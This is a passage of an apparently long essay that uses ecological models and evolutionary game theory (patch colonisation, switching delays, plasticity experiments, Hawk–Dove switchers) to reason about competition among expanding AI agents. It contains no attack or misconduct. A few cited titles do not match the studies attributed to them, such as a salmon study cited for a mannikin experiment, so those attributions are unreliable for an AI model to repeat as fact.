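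A plastic organism may also perform worse than a specialist. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* (Kalirad and Sommer, 2024) compares two strains of the roundworm. One strain always develops the predatory mouth. In the plastic strain, 11% of adults develop it on a diet of *E. coli*, and 83% on another bacterium that induces it. The plastic strain lays fewer eggs than the fixed one on the inducing diet and more on *E. coli*.

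Kalirad and Sommer put these measurements into a population model. In a well-mixed population without predation, the strain that laid more eggs on a given diet did better. When the worms could eat each other's young, the fixed strain excluded the plastic one on both diets, because even with 83% predators the plastic strain could not match a strain made up entirely of them. When the worms were spread across a grid of sites with different foods, either strain could come to dominate, depending on where each had started and where the food was, so egg counts alone would have been a poor predictor of the winner.

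Assuming that a switcher holds its site as well as a strong competitor does is therefore assuming a lot. Suppose instead that the strong competitor evicts the switcher whenever they meet, while the switcher still evicts the coloniser. The strong competitor then persists at any switching cost, because no other type can take its sites. With the same three numbers, the switcher can invade only if cS is above 0.4, which means a switching cost below 50%. All three types coexist when the cost is between about 29% and 50%, and below that range the switcher excludes the coloniser.

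Even a small disadvantage for the switcher in direct encounters helps the strong competitor. If the strong competitor evicts a switcher in one encounter out of four and is never evicted itself, the two coexist when cS is between 0.25 and 0.3. If cS is higher, the switcher excludes the strong competitor. Anyone applying the model to agents would need to know how often an agent that has just stopped expanding loses to one that has always specialised in defence, because that rate can matter as much as the switching cost.

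### What a delay does

A delay is a period in which an agent does not grow because it is changing. Suppose two agents start with equal computing capacity. One doubles its capacity every month, while the other takes three months to switch to the same strategy and doesn't grow in the meantime. By then its rival is 8 times as large. If both double monthly from then on, the ratio stays at 8 to 1. If the switcher instead doubled 1.25 times a month while its rival kept doubling monthly, it would need another year to catch up.

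Limited space may also make the gap permanent. If each agent starts with 10% of the available sites, the rival holds 80% after three months, and only 10% are still empty. If nobody can evict a settled agent, the late switcher can gain at most that remaining 10%, however fast it has become.

A lower growth rate, unlike a one-time delay, keeps widening the gap. An agent that switches at once but grows by only 0.9 doublings a month is behind by 8 to 1 after 30 months and by 64 to 1 after 60. Confusing a delay with a lower growth rate can lead to counting the same loss twice. In the first year, the agent with the three-month delay doubles 9 times, an average of 0.75 doublings per month. Someone who takes 0.75 as its growth rate and also subtracts the three months gets 6.75 doublings and a gap of 38 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Even without the subtraction, projecting 0.75 into the second year wrongly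 widens the gap, because the delay happens only once.

In the patch model, a delay affects invasion only if it recurs. Suppose each newly settled switcher has to wait τ years before it can send out colonists. Disturbance removes some switchers during the wait, so the threshold for invasion rises from c₁ to c₁e^(mτ). A wait of one year raises it from 0.2 to about 0.22, and a wait of five years raises it to 0.33. The delay makes much difference only if it is long compared with the ten years that agents keep their sites on average. If the strong competitor can also evict switchers while they wait, the threshold for a five-year wait is 0.54.

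Bacteria that switch between foods are the clearest experimental case of a delay that allows coexistence. When a bacterium uses up one food, it often stops growing for minutes or hours while it adjusts its metabolism to the next. Bloxham, Lee and Gore (2022), in *Diauxic lags explain unexpected coexistence in multi‐resource environments*, grew an *Acinetobacter* species together with *Pseudomonas aurantiaca* and diluted the mixture ten-thousandfold into fresh medium every 24 hours. *Acinetobacter* excluded *Pseudomonas* when either alanine or glutamate was the only food, but the two species coexisted when given equal amounts of both. Eight cultures with both foods started with 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% *Pseudomonas*, and all ended with between 34% and 42%.

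*Acinetobacter* grew faster on the mixture, at 0.88 per hour against 0.67 for *Pseudomonas*, but *Pseudomonas* survived because its growth paused for less time when the alanine ran out. *Acinetobacter* eats the alanine first and then needs 2 to 12 hours to recover its growth on glutamate, depending on the proportions of the two foods. *Pseudomonas* eats both from the start and pauses for an hour at most. In a simulated day, *Pseudomonas* falls from 42% of the population to 7% by the time the alanine runs out, after about ten hours, and is back at 42% when the glutamate is gone.

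The pause also explains why the mixture is stable. When *Pseudomonas* is more common than usual, fewer cells eat only alanine, so the alanine lasts longer, and the glutamate runs out sooner. This gives *Acinetobacter* more time to grow fast and *Pseudomonas* less time to catch up. When *Pseudomonas* is rare, the effects reverse and its share rises.

Bloxham and colleagues kept growth and delay separate, which avoids the double counting described above. They measured growth rates in periods before any change of food and fitted the delays to the recovery afterwards. Growth returns gradually in their formula, so a nine-hour lag has the same effect as six hours without any growth. They used these measurements to predict the outcome under 54 combinations of food supply and dilution. The two species coexisted in 42 of these, and the model had correctly predicted 30 of the 42. Heavy dilution favoured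 *Acinetobacter* because the cells then spent more of each day in the first period of growth. Changing the model so that *Pseudomonas* ate one food at a time made little difference, which suggests that the species coexist because of their different delays rather than their different diets.

Bloxham and colleagues surveyed 44 contests among five species on pairs of six foods to see how general this was. The species coexisted in 68% of the contests where the slower grower switched faster, and in 18% of the others. The survey does not show that the delay caused coexistence in each case. For a closer comparison, one pair of species coexisted on all three food mixtures where the faster grower switched more slowly. On three other mixtures, one of the two both grew and switched faster, and it excluded its rival.

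Both species in these experiments are switchers, so two species can coexist without either having a fixed strategy. Their coexistence requires a trade-off between growing fast and switching fast, and *Pseudomonas* would probably disappear if *Acinetobacter* lost its pause. The coexisting *E. coli* in the long-term experiment have a similar trade-off. *Complementary resource preferences spontaneously emerge in diauxic microbial communities* reports that, in a model of larger communities, giving every species the same pause increased diversity, and making faster growers pause longer increased it further.

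Bloxham and colleagues note that a delay at the start of growth, before the cells have used up any food, is less likely to produce coexistence than one halfway through, because it does not divide the day into two periods of competition. *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource* (2018) analyses strains that trade growth against such delays while sharing one food. It shows that three strains can coexist over a range of food levels even though, at any level within that range, at least one pair of them could not coexist alone. An invasion test should therefore introduce a switcher into the whole resident community, not only against one rival at a time.

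Shorter delays do not always help. In the nutrient model of Menge and colleagues, plants that could change faster also carried a larger constant penalty. Fixed types won when the nutrient supply was steady, and also when it fluctuated so fast that the speed needed to keep up carried too large a penalty. Plastic types won in between, and the best of them changed at a moderate speed. That moderate type could invade any other, but a nearly fixed lineage could not reach it gradually, because below a certain speed each slightly faster variant lost to a slower one. Evolution by small steps could therefore leave a lineage stuck with a fixed strategy, whereas an agent's designer could skip the intermediate speeds.

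## What experiments and simulations show about plasticity

Organisms with phenotypic plasticity are the closest living equivalent of switchers, so they can be used to check the patch model, in which a switcher that gives up little speed excludes its rivals. Some ecologists have instead expected plasticity to promote coexistence. *Phenotypic plasticity and interactions among plants* points out that plants respond to their neighbours, and even to the neighbours' species, which may let them adjust to the community they grow in and so coexist.

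Turcotte and Levine's review, *Phenotypic Plasticity and Species Coexistence*, attributed contradictions in the evidence partly to a lack of sound theory about the effects plasticity should have. They found that plasticity could affect both niche differences and competitive asymmetries, and a study that measures only one of these cannot show whether two species will coexist.

The reason is Chesson's rule that a rare newcomer grows only if the niche overlap multiplied by the resident's fitness advantage is below 1. Suppose two species respond to each other by using more different resources, so that their overlap falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the same response raises the stronger species' advantage from 1.05 to 1.5, the product rises from about 0.95 to 1.05, and the weaker species disappears despite the divergence. Convergence can instead allow the weaker species to survive. If the overlap rises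 from 0.7 to 0.8 while the advantage falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the product drops from 1.05 to 0.88.

### Separating a response from its cause

A plant that grows up beside a competitor may change its leaves or roots in response, and it also loses light, water and nutrients. Turcotte and Levine (2018), in *An experimental test of the impact of phenotypic plasticity on species coexistence*, note that most earlier experiments did not separate these two effects. In a field experiment with five species of annual plants, they grew seedlings next to their own species, next to a competitor or alone. After several weeks they removed these early neighbours and measured how the plants performed in competition. They did this for every pair of species, fitted a competition model to the results, and used it to calculate niche and fitness differences.

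These treatments provide the data an invasion calculation needs. When a species is rare, nearly all its neighbours belong to the other species, so its individuals have the traits those neighbours induce, while the residents have grown up among their own species. Coefficients measured on plants from a single mixture may be wrong for both groups.

The early neighbours changed the plants' leaf shape, growth rate when rare and sensitivity to both kinds of competitor. The direction of the effect differed between pairs. In some cases, plants that had responded to another species suffered more from later competition, which made coexistence less likely.

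*Competitor-induced plasticity modifies the interactions and predicted competitive outcomes between annual plants* (2025) reports more consistent results from a later experiment on four annual species. Early competition tended to make plants more sensitive to later competitors, especially those of other species, so plasticity lowered the predicted likelihood that pairs of species would coexist.

The Lotka–Volterra formula shows how this can happen. If each species harms its rival 0.9 times as much as it harms itself, either one can grow when rare, at a tenth of its uncrowded rate. If plasticity then raises the harm within each species by 10% and the harm between species by 30%, the ratio rises to 1.06. Neither species can now invade the other, so whichever is established first keeps the other out.

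The results of both experiments could partly reflect stunting, because a seedling stunted by early neighbours remains small even after their removal ends the competition. Stollewerk, Kratina and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity in climate change responses*, distinguish active plasticity, such as growing faster to escape predators, from passive plasticity, such as growing more slowly when resources run short. Some of the added sensitivity in the annual plants could be passive, and passive plasticity is a poor model for an agent that changes its strategy because another would work better.

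The most direct evidence that plasticity can help species coexist comes from two aquatic plants. *Phenotypic plasticity promotes species coexistence* (2022) combines experiments with theory to show that the plants' plastic responses to competition allow them to coexist where exclusion is otherwise predicted. Because the exclusion is a prediction, the finding depends on the theory as well as the experiments. Common measures of niche differentiation did not capture the effect.

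Such measures could miss it. Suppose each individual of species 2 harms species 1 by 1.1 units and its own species by 1 unit, so species 1 declines when rare. If growing up among species 2 changes the plants of species 1 so that the harm falls to 0.8, species 1 increases instead. An experimenter who measured plants raised among their own kind would get 1.1 and wrongly predict exclusion.

### Which species gains from the change

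Plasticity in different traits can have opposite effects, even within one group of plants. *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions* compared the plasticity of species' traits with how much their niches differed. Plasticity in reproductive timing and in the shape of the curve relating photosynthesis to light was associated with larger niche differences, while plasticity in leaf nitrogen and in the light level at which photosynthesis stops rising was associated with smaller ones. These are correlations, and other differences between the species might explain them.

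*Germination phenology alters species coexistence outcomes* reports a more controlled test, in which researchers changed when five annual species from southern California germinated. These shifts could promote coexistence when they favored the weaker competitor, but sometimes they made the stronger one dominant. The researchers set the timing themselves, so the experiment did not measure plasticity.

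In a real community many species respond at once. Yang, Shen and colleagues studied this in *Shifts in above- and below-ground trait dissimilarity under competition* (2026), using 5,818 seedlings of seven tree species that grow together in a forest in eastern China. They planted the seedlings in a greenhouse, either alone or in pots with one seedling of each species, under nine combinations of light, soil moisture and phosphorus. Each year for three years they dug up some of the pots and measured the seedlings' leaves, stems and fine roots. All the seeds of a species came from one mother tree, and fewer than 5% of the seedlings had died by the second harvest, so the early changes in traits probably reflect plasticity much more than differences in which genotypes survived.

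When grown with neighbours, the species became 8% more alike above ground, mainly in leaf area and height, and 12.8% more different in their fine roots. Yang and colleagues measured competition by taking the difference between each seedling's dry weight and the average for its species when grown alone, then dividing it by the sum of the two. A 5-gram seedling scores 0.5 if its species averages 15 grams when grown alone.

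Species that converged more above ground had lower scores in the same year. Species whose roots diverged more had lower scores the following year, but the predictors in that analysis together explained only about 2% of the variation. Harvesting killed the seedlings, so the second result also relies on comparing the roots of one set of plants with the growth of another.

Shen and Yang's explanation in *When trees compete*, an account for general readers, is that convergence above ground makes competition for light less one-sided, while different roots let the species use the soil differently. In Chesson's terms, the first change would be equalising and the second stabilising. The experiment does not test this directly, because it compared seedlings in mixed pots, which began with six neighbours each, with seedlings grown alone. Stable coexistence depends on whether neighbours of other species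 do a seedling less harm than the same number of its own species would, and this comparison cannot show that.

### When the winner depends on the place

In the patch model, the same species wins every contest, wherever it takes place. In the simulations of *Trait plasticity alters the range of possible coexistence conditions*, plasticity let the competitive ranking shift across the landscape, which allowed species to coexist over a wider range of disturbance levels, competitive differences and spatial patterns. Plasticity also let more species persist in simulations that began with many.

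A small change to the patch model shows how a shifting ranking can help. With m = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.3, the strong competitor excludes the coloniser. Now suppose the coloniser wins every contest on a share h of the sites, and colonists of both types land at random.

While the coloniser is rare, its rival holds half of the sites. A colonist that lands where the rival is stronger has an even chance of finding the site empty. If it settles, it stays for five years on average, long enough to send out 1.5 colonists. A colonist that lands where its own type is stronger always gets the site, stays for ten years and sends out 3. The coloniser therefore increases when rare if

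0.75(1 − h) + 3h > 1

which means that h must be above 1/9. The same reasoning for a rare strong competitor, facing a coloniser that holds two-thirds of the sites, gives

2(1 − h) + (2/9)h > 1

which means that h must be below 9/16. Both types persist if the coloniser wins on between about 11% and 56% of the sites. Above that range, the coloniser excludes the strong competitor.

This calculation does not require plasticity, because two fixed types that were each stronger in different places would coexist just as well. Plasticity helps coexistence if it creates or enlarges such local differences, but it can also remove them. If the coloniser learned to win on more and more sites, it would first become able to coexist with its rival and then eliminate it.

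Individuals can also vary without responding to anything, and this variation can change which species wins in a way that is less helpful to coexistence. *Intra-specific variability and the competition-colonisation trade-off* models two plant species whose juveniles differ in growth rate. When both species reach a patch, the fastest-growing juvenile takes it. This favours the species with more offspring, because it has more chances of producing an exceptionally fast one.

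Suppose growth rates follow a bell curve and one juvenile of the faster-growing species competes with ten of the slower one. Even if its expected growth is one standard deviation higher than theirs, it wins only about a third of the time. In some runs of the model, this effect reversed the competitive ranking and excluded the species with the higher average growth. The two species could coexist when their average growth and fecundity lay close to a trade-off curve.

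Other work on individual variation is similarly divided. *Variation between individuals fosters regional species coexistence* (2018) cites theory on why such variation often hinders coexistence within a single place, partly because it amplifies chance fluctuations in numbers, which favours abundant species over those recovering from rarity. It argues, however, that variation helps species coexist across a region. Godoy, González-Muñoz and Hart, in *Effects of intraspecific variation in a native species' phenology on its coexistence*, predicted that variation in the timing of a native plant's life cycle would let it coexist with an introduced *Lactuca* species where one would otherwise exclude the other, but they could not rule out different outcomes for that pair.

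Plasticity can also help a weaker competitor without changing how it competes. *Local adaptation, phenotypic plasticity, and species coexistence* (Fontanari, Matos and Santos, 2023) simulated two species on a grid where each patch had its own ideal body type. Only the weaker competitor was plastic, and both species migrated at the same rate. In each generation, individuals survived or died according to how well they matched their patch, and the survivors then competed.

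In these simulations, conditions in a typical patch differ enough from the average that an individual suited to average conditions has a survival probability of about 0.37 there. A plastic individual that adjusts perfectly has a probability close to 1 if plasticity itself does not reduce survival. The non-plastic species can adapt to a patch over generations, but migrants suited to other patches keep arriving.

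Fontanari and colleagues found that both species persisted in most patches if the patches differed enough and migration was frequent enough, even when plasticity reduced survival somewhat. Without those differences, the non-plastic species always won. An invasion test using only the competition coefficients would predict exclusion because it leaves out survival and migration. The result also depends on the stronger competitor being unable to adjust to each patch. If it could do so equally well, the weaker species would lose its compensating advantage and presumably disappear.

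### Plastic residents and plastic invaders

*Phenotypic plasticity opposes species invasions by altering fitness surface* examines what happens when both species are plastic. Peacor and colleagues simulated animals that feed on plants while a predator comes and goes. Feeding lets the animals reproduce but exposes them to the predator. Plastic animals, which can sense whether the predator is present, evolved over many generations to eat almost all the time when it was absent and almost never when it was there. Non-plastic animals had to behave the same way in both cases and evolved to eat about 45% of the time.

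The residents evolved for 100,000 time steps before invaders began to arrive, on average one every ten steps. The invaders started with random feeding habits because their ancestors had never lived there. When neither species was plastic, the invader replaced the resident after 20,300 steps on average. When both were plastic, it failed in all 20 runs, each lasting two million steps. There was no sign of an invasion until the residents' background death rate was 40% higher than the invaders'.

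Plasticity protected the residents by making small mistakes more harmful. An animal that cannot sense predators and eats slightly too little loses food, but it also avoids some attacks. A plastic animal that eats too little while the predator is away loses food and gains no safety. For the same small departure from the best behaviour, plastic animals lost 16 times as much fitness as non-plastic ones. The newcomers, which had not had time to adapt, were therefore at a much greater disadvantage.

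Peacor and colleagues conclude that plasticity destabilises coexistence within one place because it makes slight differences between competitors matter more. In their simulations, non-plastic competitors persisted together for long periods at intermediate numbers, whereas a successful plastic invader stayed scarce for a while and then took over quickly. But one species eventually replaced the other in the non-plastic runs too. The two were nearly identical, so their long overlap looks more like slow drift than stable coexistence, and the simulations show that plasticity speeds up exclusion, not that it breaks up a stable pair.

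They also argue that plasticity stabilises coexistence across a region, because residents that respond well to local conditions can keep out species from elsewhere. This is an inference, since they simulated only one habitat. The protection goes to whichever species arrived and adapted first, and it would not help a species that had become rare in its own area. An invader that could copy the residents' behaviour on arrival would avoid the disadvantage that kept newcomers out.

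### Limited repertoires

In most of these studies, each species can change only within its own limits. An oak seedling can grow taller beside its neighbours, but it remains an oak. In the model by Fontanari and colleagues, the plastic species adjusts its body to every patch but never becomes the stronger competitor. Such limits can preserve the differences that let species coexist. The studies therefore do not test what happens when one type can adopt any strategy its rivals use.

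Peacor and colleagues come closest to this test when they introduce plastic invaders to non-plastic residents. A plastic animal can inherit any pair of feeding rates, one for when the predator is present and one for when it is absent. It can therefore match a non-plastic animal by using the same rate for both, or it can do better. When background death rates were equal, the plastic invaders replaced the residents very quickly, and the basic pattern persisted even when plasticity carried a moderately large penalty. This agrees with the patch model.

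Even this is only a partial test, because the simulation had no second fixed type with its own niche. A type with a wide repertoire may also lose to a specialist if it performs the specialist's strategy less consistently. The plastic roundworms lost this way when they mixed freely with pure predators that could eat their young. Anyone who cites the aquatic plants as evidence that flexible AI agents would coexist has to show that a comparable limit applies to the agents.

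## Telling a mix of behaviours from a mix of types

If individuals can switch strategies, two strategies can both persist after one of the two types that used to follow them has disappeared. For example, restrained and aggressive behaviour might stay equally common for generations while every always-restrained lineage dies out and flexible individuals take over its role. Biologists who study animal fights have analysed this problem in a game simple enough to solve by hand.

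### The Hawk–Dove game

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species rarely injure each other seriously when they fight. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species, but they showed that it can also benefit the individual. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative does better once most of a population follows it.

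The simplest game in this tradition has two strategies. A Hawk fights for a prize until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares the prize with another Dove. Suppose the prize raises reproductive success by V = 2 and an injury lowers it by C = 4. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2, and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 1 each.

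If a share h of opponents play Hawk, then playing Hawk earns −h + 2(1 − h) and playing Dove earns 1 − h. Both earn 0.5 when h is 1/2. Hawk earns more than Dove when h is below 1/2 and less when h is above it, so the population returns to the balance. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, give the general rule that the balance lies at h = V/C whenever the value of the prize, V, is less than the loss from injury, C.

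This result gives how often individuals play Hawk, but not which ones do. Half of the population could be Hawks for life and the other half Doves for life, or every individual could toss a coin before each contest to decide which to play. Both populations have the same mix of contests (a quarter Hawk against Hawk, half Hawk against Dove, and a quarter Dove against Dove) and the same average payoff of 0.5, so someone who recorded only behaviour could not tell them apart.

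In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out this ambiguity and also found it in contests without injury, which the more persistent animal wins. In theory, persistence in these contests should vary widely, either between individuals or from one contest to the next in the same individual. He cited a study of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests do vary widely in length. This supports the theory but doesn't show which kind of variation is responsible.

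### When only some individuals can change

Now suppose that 30% of the population are Hawks for life and the other 70% can play either way. To keep half of all play at Hawk, the flexible individuals must play it with a probability q that satisfies

0.3 + 0.7q = 0.5

so they play Hawk about 29% of the time. If fixed Hawks rise to 40% of the population, the flexible individuals play Hawk only 17% of the time, and if fixed Hawks reach 50%, they never play it. Everybody earns 0.5 throughout this range.

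The mix of behaviours is therefore stable even though the mix of types is not. If fixed Hawks become rare by chance, flexible individuals play Hawk more often, so the fixed Hawks have no advantage that would help them recover, and the types fail the invasion rule for stable coexistence. The fixed Hawks' share can drift to zero without any lasting change in how often individuals play Hawk.

Small differences in payoff can determine the mix of fixed and flexible individuals when drift alone would not. If flexibility lowers an individual's payoff by 0.01 per contest, fixed Hawks do slightly better and increase to just over half of the population. The flexible individuals then always play Dove, and fixed Doves could replace them because they behave identically without losing the 0.01. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, concluded from a series of models that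 natural selection distinguishes, in subtle ways, between a mixture of fixed types and a single type that mixes its behaviour. In simulations of finite populations, Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, found that a single mixing type evolves much less often than earlier work had reported. How often it evolved depended on population size, the kind of competition and the starting strategies.

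Flexible and fixed types can coexist stably if responding to conditions carries a fitness penalty and becomes less useful as more individuals do it. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a model in which some animals sacrifice some fitness to find out which of two options is currently better, while others always do what is good on average. The responsive animals have the better option largely to themselves when they are few, but as their number grows, they crowd each other and the information becomes less useful. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* reaches a similar result with a foraging game whose only evolutionarily stable outcome includes different degrees of responsiveness.

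### A switcher that knows its opponent

An individual that tosses a coin knows nothing about its opponent. Consider instead a switcher that recognises other types. It yields to Hawks, takes the whole prize from Doves and shares with its own kind. Maynard Smith and Price included a similar strategy, called Bully, in their simulations. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoffs to the type in each row are:

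| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switcher | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The switcher earns the same as a Dove against Hawks and 1 more against everyone else, so it does better than the Dove in any population that isn't all Hawks. When the first switchers arrive in a population of half Hawks and half Doves, they earn 1 on average while the residents earn 0.5, and the Doves decline until they disappear.

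The Hawks survive. Switchers treat Hawks as Doves did and share with each other as Doves did, so the remaining two types play the original game with switchers in the Doves' place. The population settles at half Hawks and half switchers, and both types earn 0.5. A returning Dove would earn nothing, because Hawks and switchers would both take the prize from it.

The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2013), a set of course solutions, derives this outcome for any prize worth less than the injury. The solutions wrongly list the original mix of Hawks and Doves as evolutionarily stable in the larger game. It isn't stable, because a rare switcher in that mix earns twice as much as the residents.

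A quarter of the contests are still fights, half are one-sided and a quarter end in sharing. Even someone who followed each individual for years would record only Hawks and Doves, because a switcher has no reason to behave aggressively once there are no Doves left. An observer could tell switchers from Doves only if a real Dove arrived and lost the prize to a switcher. Similarly, a population of AI agents could look half restrained after every unconditionally restrained agent had gone.

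The calculation assumes that switchers recognise a Hawk before it hurts them, but Maynard Smith and Price's Bully has to find out by fighting. In their simulations, Bully averaged 4.9 points against Hawks, while Mouse, a strategy that retreats from the first dangerous attack, averaged 19.5. If a switcher in the simple game loses an average of k in each meeting with a Hawk, Hawks settle at 1/(2 − k) of the population, which is 56% when k is 0.2. Doves still cannot return unless k is above 0.5, a quarter of the value of the prize.

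### When being unable to change pays

A switcher can do whatever a Hawk does, but it does not eliminate Hawks. Its best reply to a Hawk is to yield, because fighting would earn it −1 instead of 0. A rare Hawk among switchers therefore wins every prize without a fight, because they can adjust to its behaviour while it does not adjust to theirs. The Hawk earns 2, and the switchers earn 1.

This works only if opponents can tell who will not back down. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if animals avoid reckless fighters, an individual can gain by faking uncontrollable rage, but once many fake it, others gain by challenging them. An individual might then gain from a kind of madness that others could recognise but not fake. They suggested that musth in male elephants may be an example. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face, and other elephants keep away from him. An AI agent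 that could not back down would likewise gain only if its rivals knew this and could yield.

Opponents do not need to recognise anyone if they can learn from their own results. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, give an example with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each player scores one point for every other player who chose the opposite action. If everybody chooses at random, the average score is 2. Now let one player always choose the second action while the other four learn. The learners shift towards the first action until both actions earn them the same. If they choose the second action with probability p, this happens when

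3p + 1 = 3(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. The fixed player then scores 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67, and the learners still score 2.

The advantage disappears if too many players fix their choice. With two players fixed on the second action, all three learners choose the first, and the fixed players score 3 each. With three fixed players, their scores drop back to 2 and the two learners score 3. McNamara and colleagues also let the learning rules evolve, in this kind of game and in Hawk–Dove. In many cases, selection favoured individuals biased towards either action over unbiased ones, and this could split a population of learners into genetically different types.

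A player can also gain by learning less precisely than its opponent. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) studied pairs of players who sometimes reconsider their strategy and are more likely to change it the more they would gain. In their example from the snowdrift game (also called Hawk–Dove), a player who yields to an aggressive opponent gets 0.1 and would get 0 by fighting. Because the loss is only 0.1, a player who is not very sensitive to payoffs switches to fighting 45% of the times it reconsiders. Its more sensitive opponent then usually yields, and the roles reverse. The less sensitive player now gets 1.5 and would get 1 by yielding, which it does only 27% of the time. It therefore spends more time in the better position.

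When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve in this game, it stopped rising at a moderate level. But the more sensitive player did better in other versions of the snowdrift game and in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity kept rising.

Inflexible aggression fails against opponents who fight back. Suppose a type shares with its own kind but fights every Hawk. A Hawk then earns −1 in every contest, and the retaliators earn more as long as they sometimes meet each other, so the Hawks die out. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulations, a rare Hawk among Retaliators averaged −18.1 points, and the Retaliators averaged 29. But while Hawks remain, an individual who yields to them earns more than one who fights, so each would prefer to leave the fighting to others. Outside penalties on aggression could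 avoid that problem.

### What decides an animal's tactic

In foraging birds, a settled habit can be hard to tell from a fixed trait. Producers look for food, and scroungers eat what others have found. Scroungers do well when producers are common and badly when producers are rare, just as Hawks do well when Doves are common. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, observed great tits in five subpopulations at a feeding task that the birds had to learn. Within four weeks the birds in each area had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept to their tactic over three years. Birds that arrived late or learned slowly were more likely to scrounge, and larger, denser subpopulations had a higher proportion of scroungers. These patterns suggest that a bird's circumstances influence its tactic, but they do not show whether an established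 scrounger could still change.

An experiment with nutmeg mannikins, small seed-eating birds, tested this directly. *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, a study of salmon, describes how Morand-Ferron and colleagues regrouped the mannikins by how much they had scrounged. After about three days, flocks of the most frequent scroungers produced and scrounged as often as flocks of the least frequent. If the habit had been fixed, the frequent scroungers would have gone on scrounging more than the others, so mannikins evidently choose their tactic according to the birds around them.

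In many species, males also have more than one way of getting access to females. Some guard a territory, while others sneak in. The biologist Mart Gross argued in an influential 1996 review that most of these alternatives are tactics within one conditional strategy that all the males share, such as "fight if large, sneak if small". Plaistow, Johnstone and colleagues (2004), in *Evolution of alternative mating tactics*, likewise note that researchers have attributed most such cases to age, size or condition, and only a few to a stable mixture of inherited strategies.

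Comparing the average success of the tactics helps to distinguish these explanations. *Mixed strategies* (1982), a chapter of Maynard Smith's book on evolutionary game theory, separates a true mixed strategy, in which the actions are equally successful, from a conditional one, in which some individuals make "the best of a bad job". Suppose horned males father three offspring on average and hornless males one. If horn growth depended on a gene, the hornless form would disappear. If it depends on food, both forms can persist, as long as a poorly fed male that grew horns would father fewer than one offspring.

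In the dung beetle *Onthophagus taurus*, the food a larva receives affects whether the adult male has horns, according to *Territorial-sneaker games with non-uniform interactions and female mate choice*. The male does not choose his form in any ordinary sense, and his genes do not fix it in advance. Orangutans are more flexible. Some adult males stop developing and may mate by sneaking. *Similar Survival Rates of Territorial and Sneaker Males in a Polymorphic Damselfly* reports that these males tend to stay that way while there are mature males in their group, but can mature later.

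Purely genetic cases are rarer. *The role of genetic diversity in the evolution* gives the example of the ruff, a wading bird in which some males defend mating territories and others wait at the edges and try to mate when the owner is distracted. The marine isopod *Paracerceis sculpta* has three inherited forms of male, and *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives morph ratios* reports good evidence that they are equally successful on average, as a stable mixture of inherited types requires. In most species with alternative tactics, both genes and environment affect which tactic an animal uses, and *Spatial structure could explain the maintenance of alternative reproductive tactics* calls the division into genetic and conditional tactics controversial.

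### What to record

*Guides and cheats*, a study of the birds that lead people to honey, notes that research into how common each foraging tactic is has left unclear whether individuals keep to one tactic or switch. Finding out requires observing the same individuals repeatedly. In the Hawk–Dove game, ten contests per individual would be enough to distinguish lifelong Hawks and Doves from individuals that toss a coin before each contest. The fixed types behave the same way all ten times, which a coin-tosser does in only one of every 512 sets of ten, on average. Darmis, Vezyrakis and Guenther (2025), in *Male reproductive tactics in house mice*, collected such repeated observations by following 244 males throughout their lives and classing each male as territorial or roaming in each monthly interval.

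However, consistent behaviour does not prove that an individual cannot change. McNamara and colleagues point out that learning alone can push the members of a group towards opposite habits. A researcher therefore also has to change the conditions, either by regrouping the individuals, as in the mannikin experiment, or by changing what they compete for. Trimmer and colleagues calculate what happens to populations that looked identical just after the prize loses half its value. With the payoffs used here, the prize falls from 2 to 1, so lifelong Hawks earn −0.25, lifelong Doves earn 0.25, and individuals that keep tossing a coin earn 0. Individuals that all adjust to the new prize play Hawk only a quarter of the time and earn 0.375.

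Adjusting well does not always raise the average payoff. If the prize rises from 2 to 3, individuals that adjust play Hawk three-quarters of the time and injure each other so often that they average only 0.375, while a population that stayed at half Hawk would average 1. Low payoffs after a change are therefore poor evidence that individuals failed to respond.

Finally, researchers have to follow descendants to see which lineages persist. Sons can resemble their fathers even when a tactic is not fixed. *Alternative mating strategies in the Wellington tree weta expressed via genetic polymorphism* traces the mating types of a large New Zealand insect to a genetic difference, but it also describes the rival hypothesis, in which males inherit a threshold. Males in good enough condition to pass the threshold develop one form, and the rest develop the other. Researchers can distinguish the two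 hypotheses by raising brothers on different amounts of food and seeing whether their tactics differ.

Researchers need the same records for AI agents that choose between aggressive and passive goals, with copies and successor versions in place of offspring. The test should include rivals that are easy to displace, because an agent that yields to every strong opponent may be either a Dove or a switcher.

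## Agents with bounded or costly goals that expand as a means

An agent that doesn't value expansion for its own sake can still spread as fast as one that does, because it needs the resources for something else or wants to keep them from a rival. Its strategy changes while its final goal stays the same. If every agent could do this equally well, competition would not favour one goal over another, and each lineage would end up with roughly its initial share. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how close the real world would come to that. Much of their argument concerns the settlement of space, which is a hard test for goals unrelated to growth because there is a lot of unclaimed territory and probably nobody to keep order.

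### Eudaimonians and Locusts

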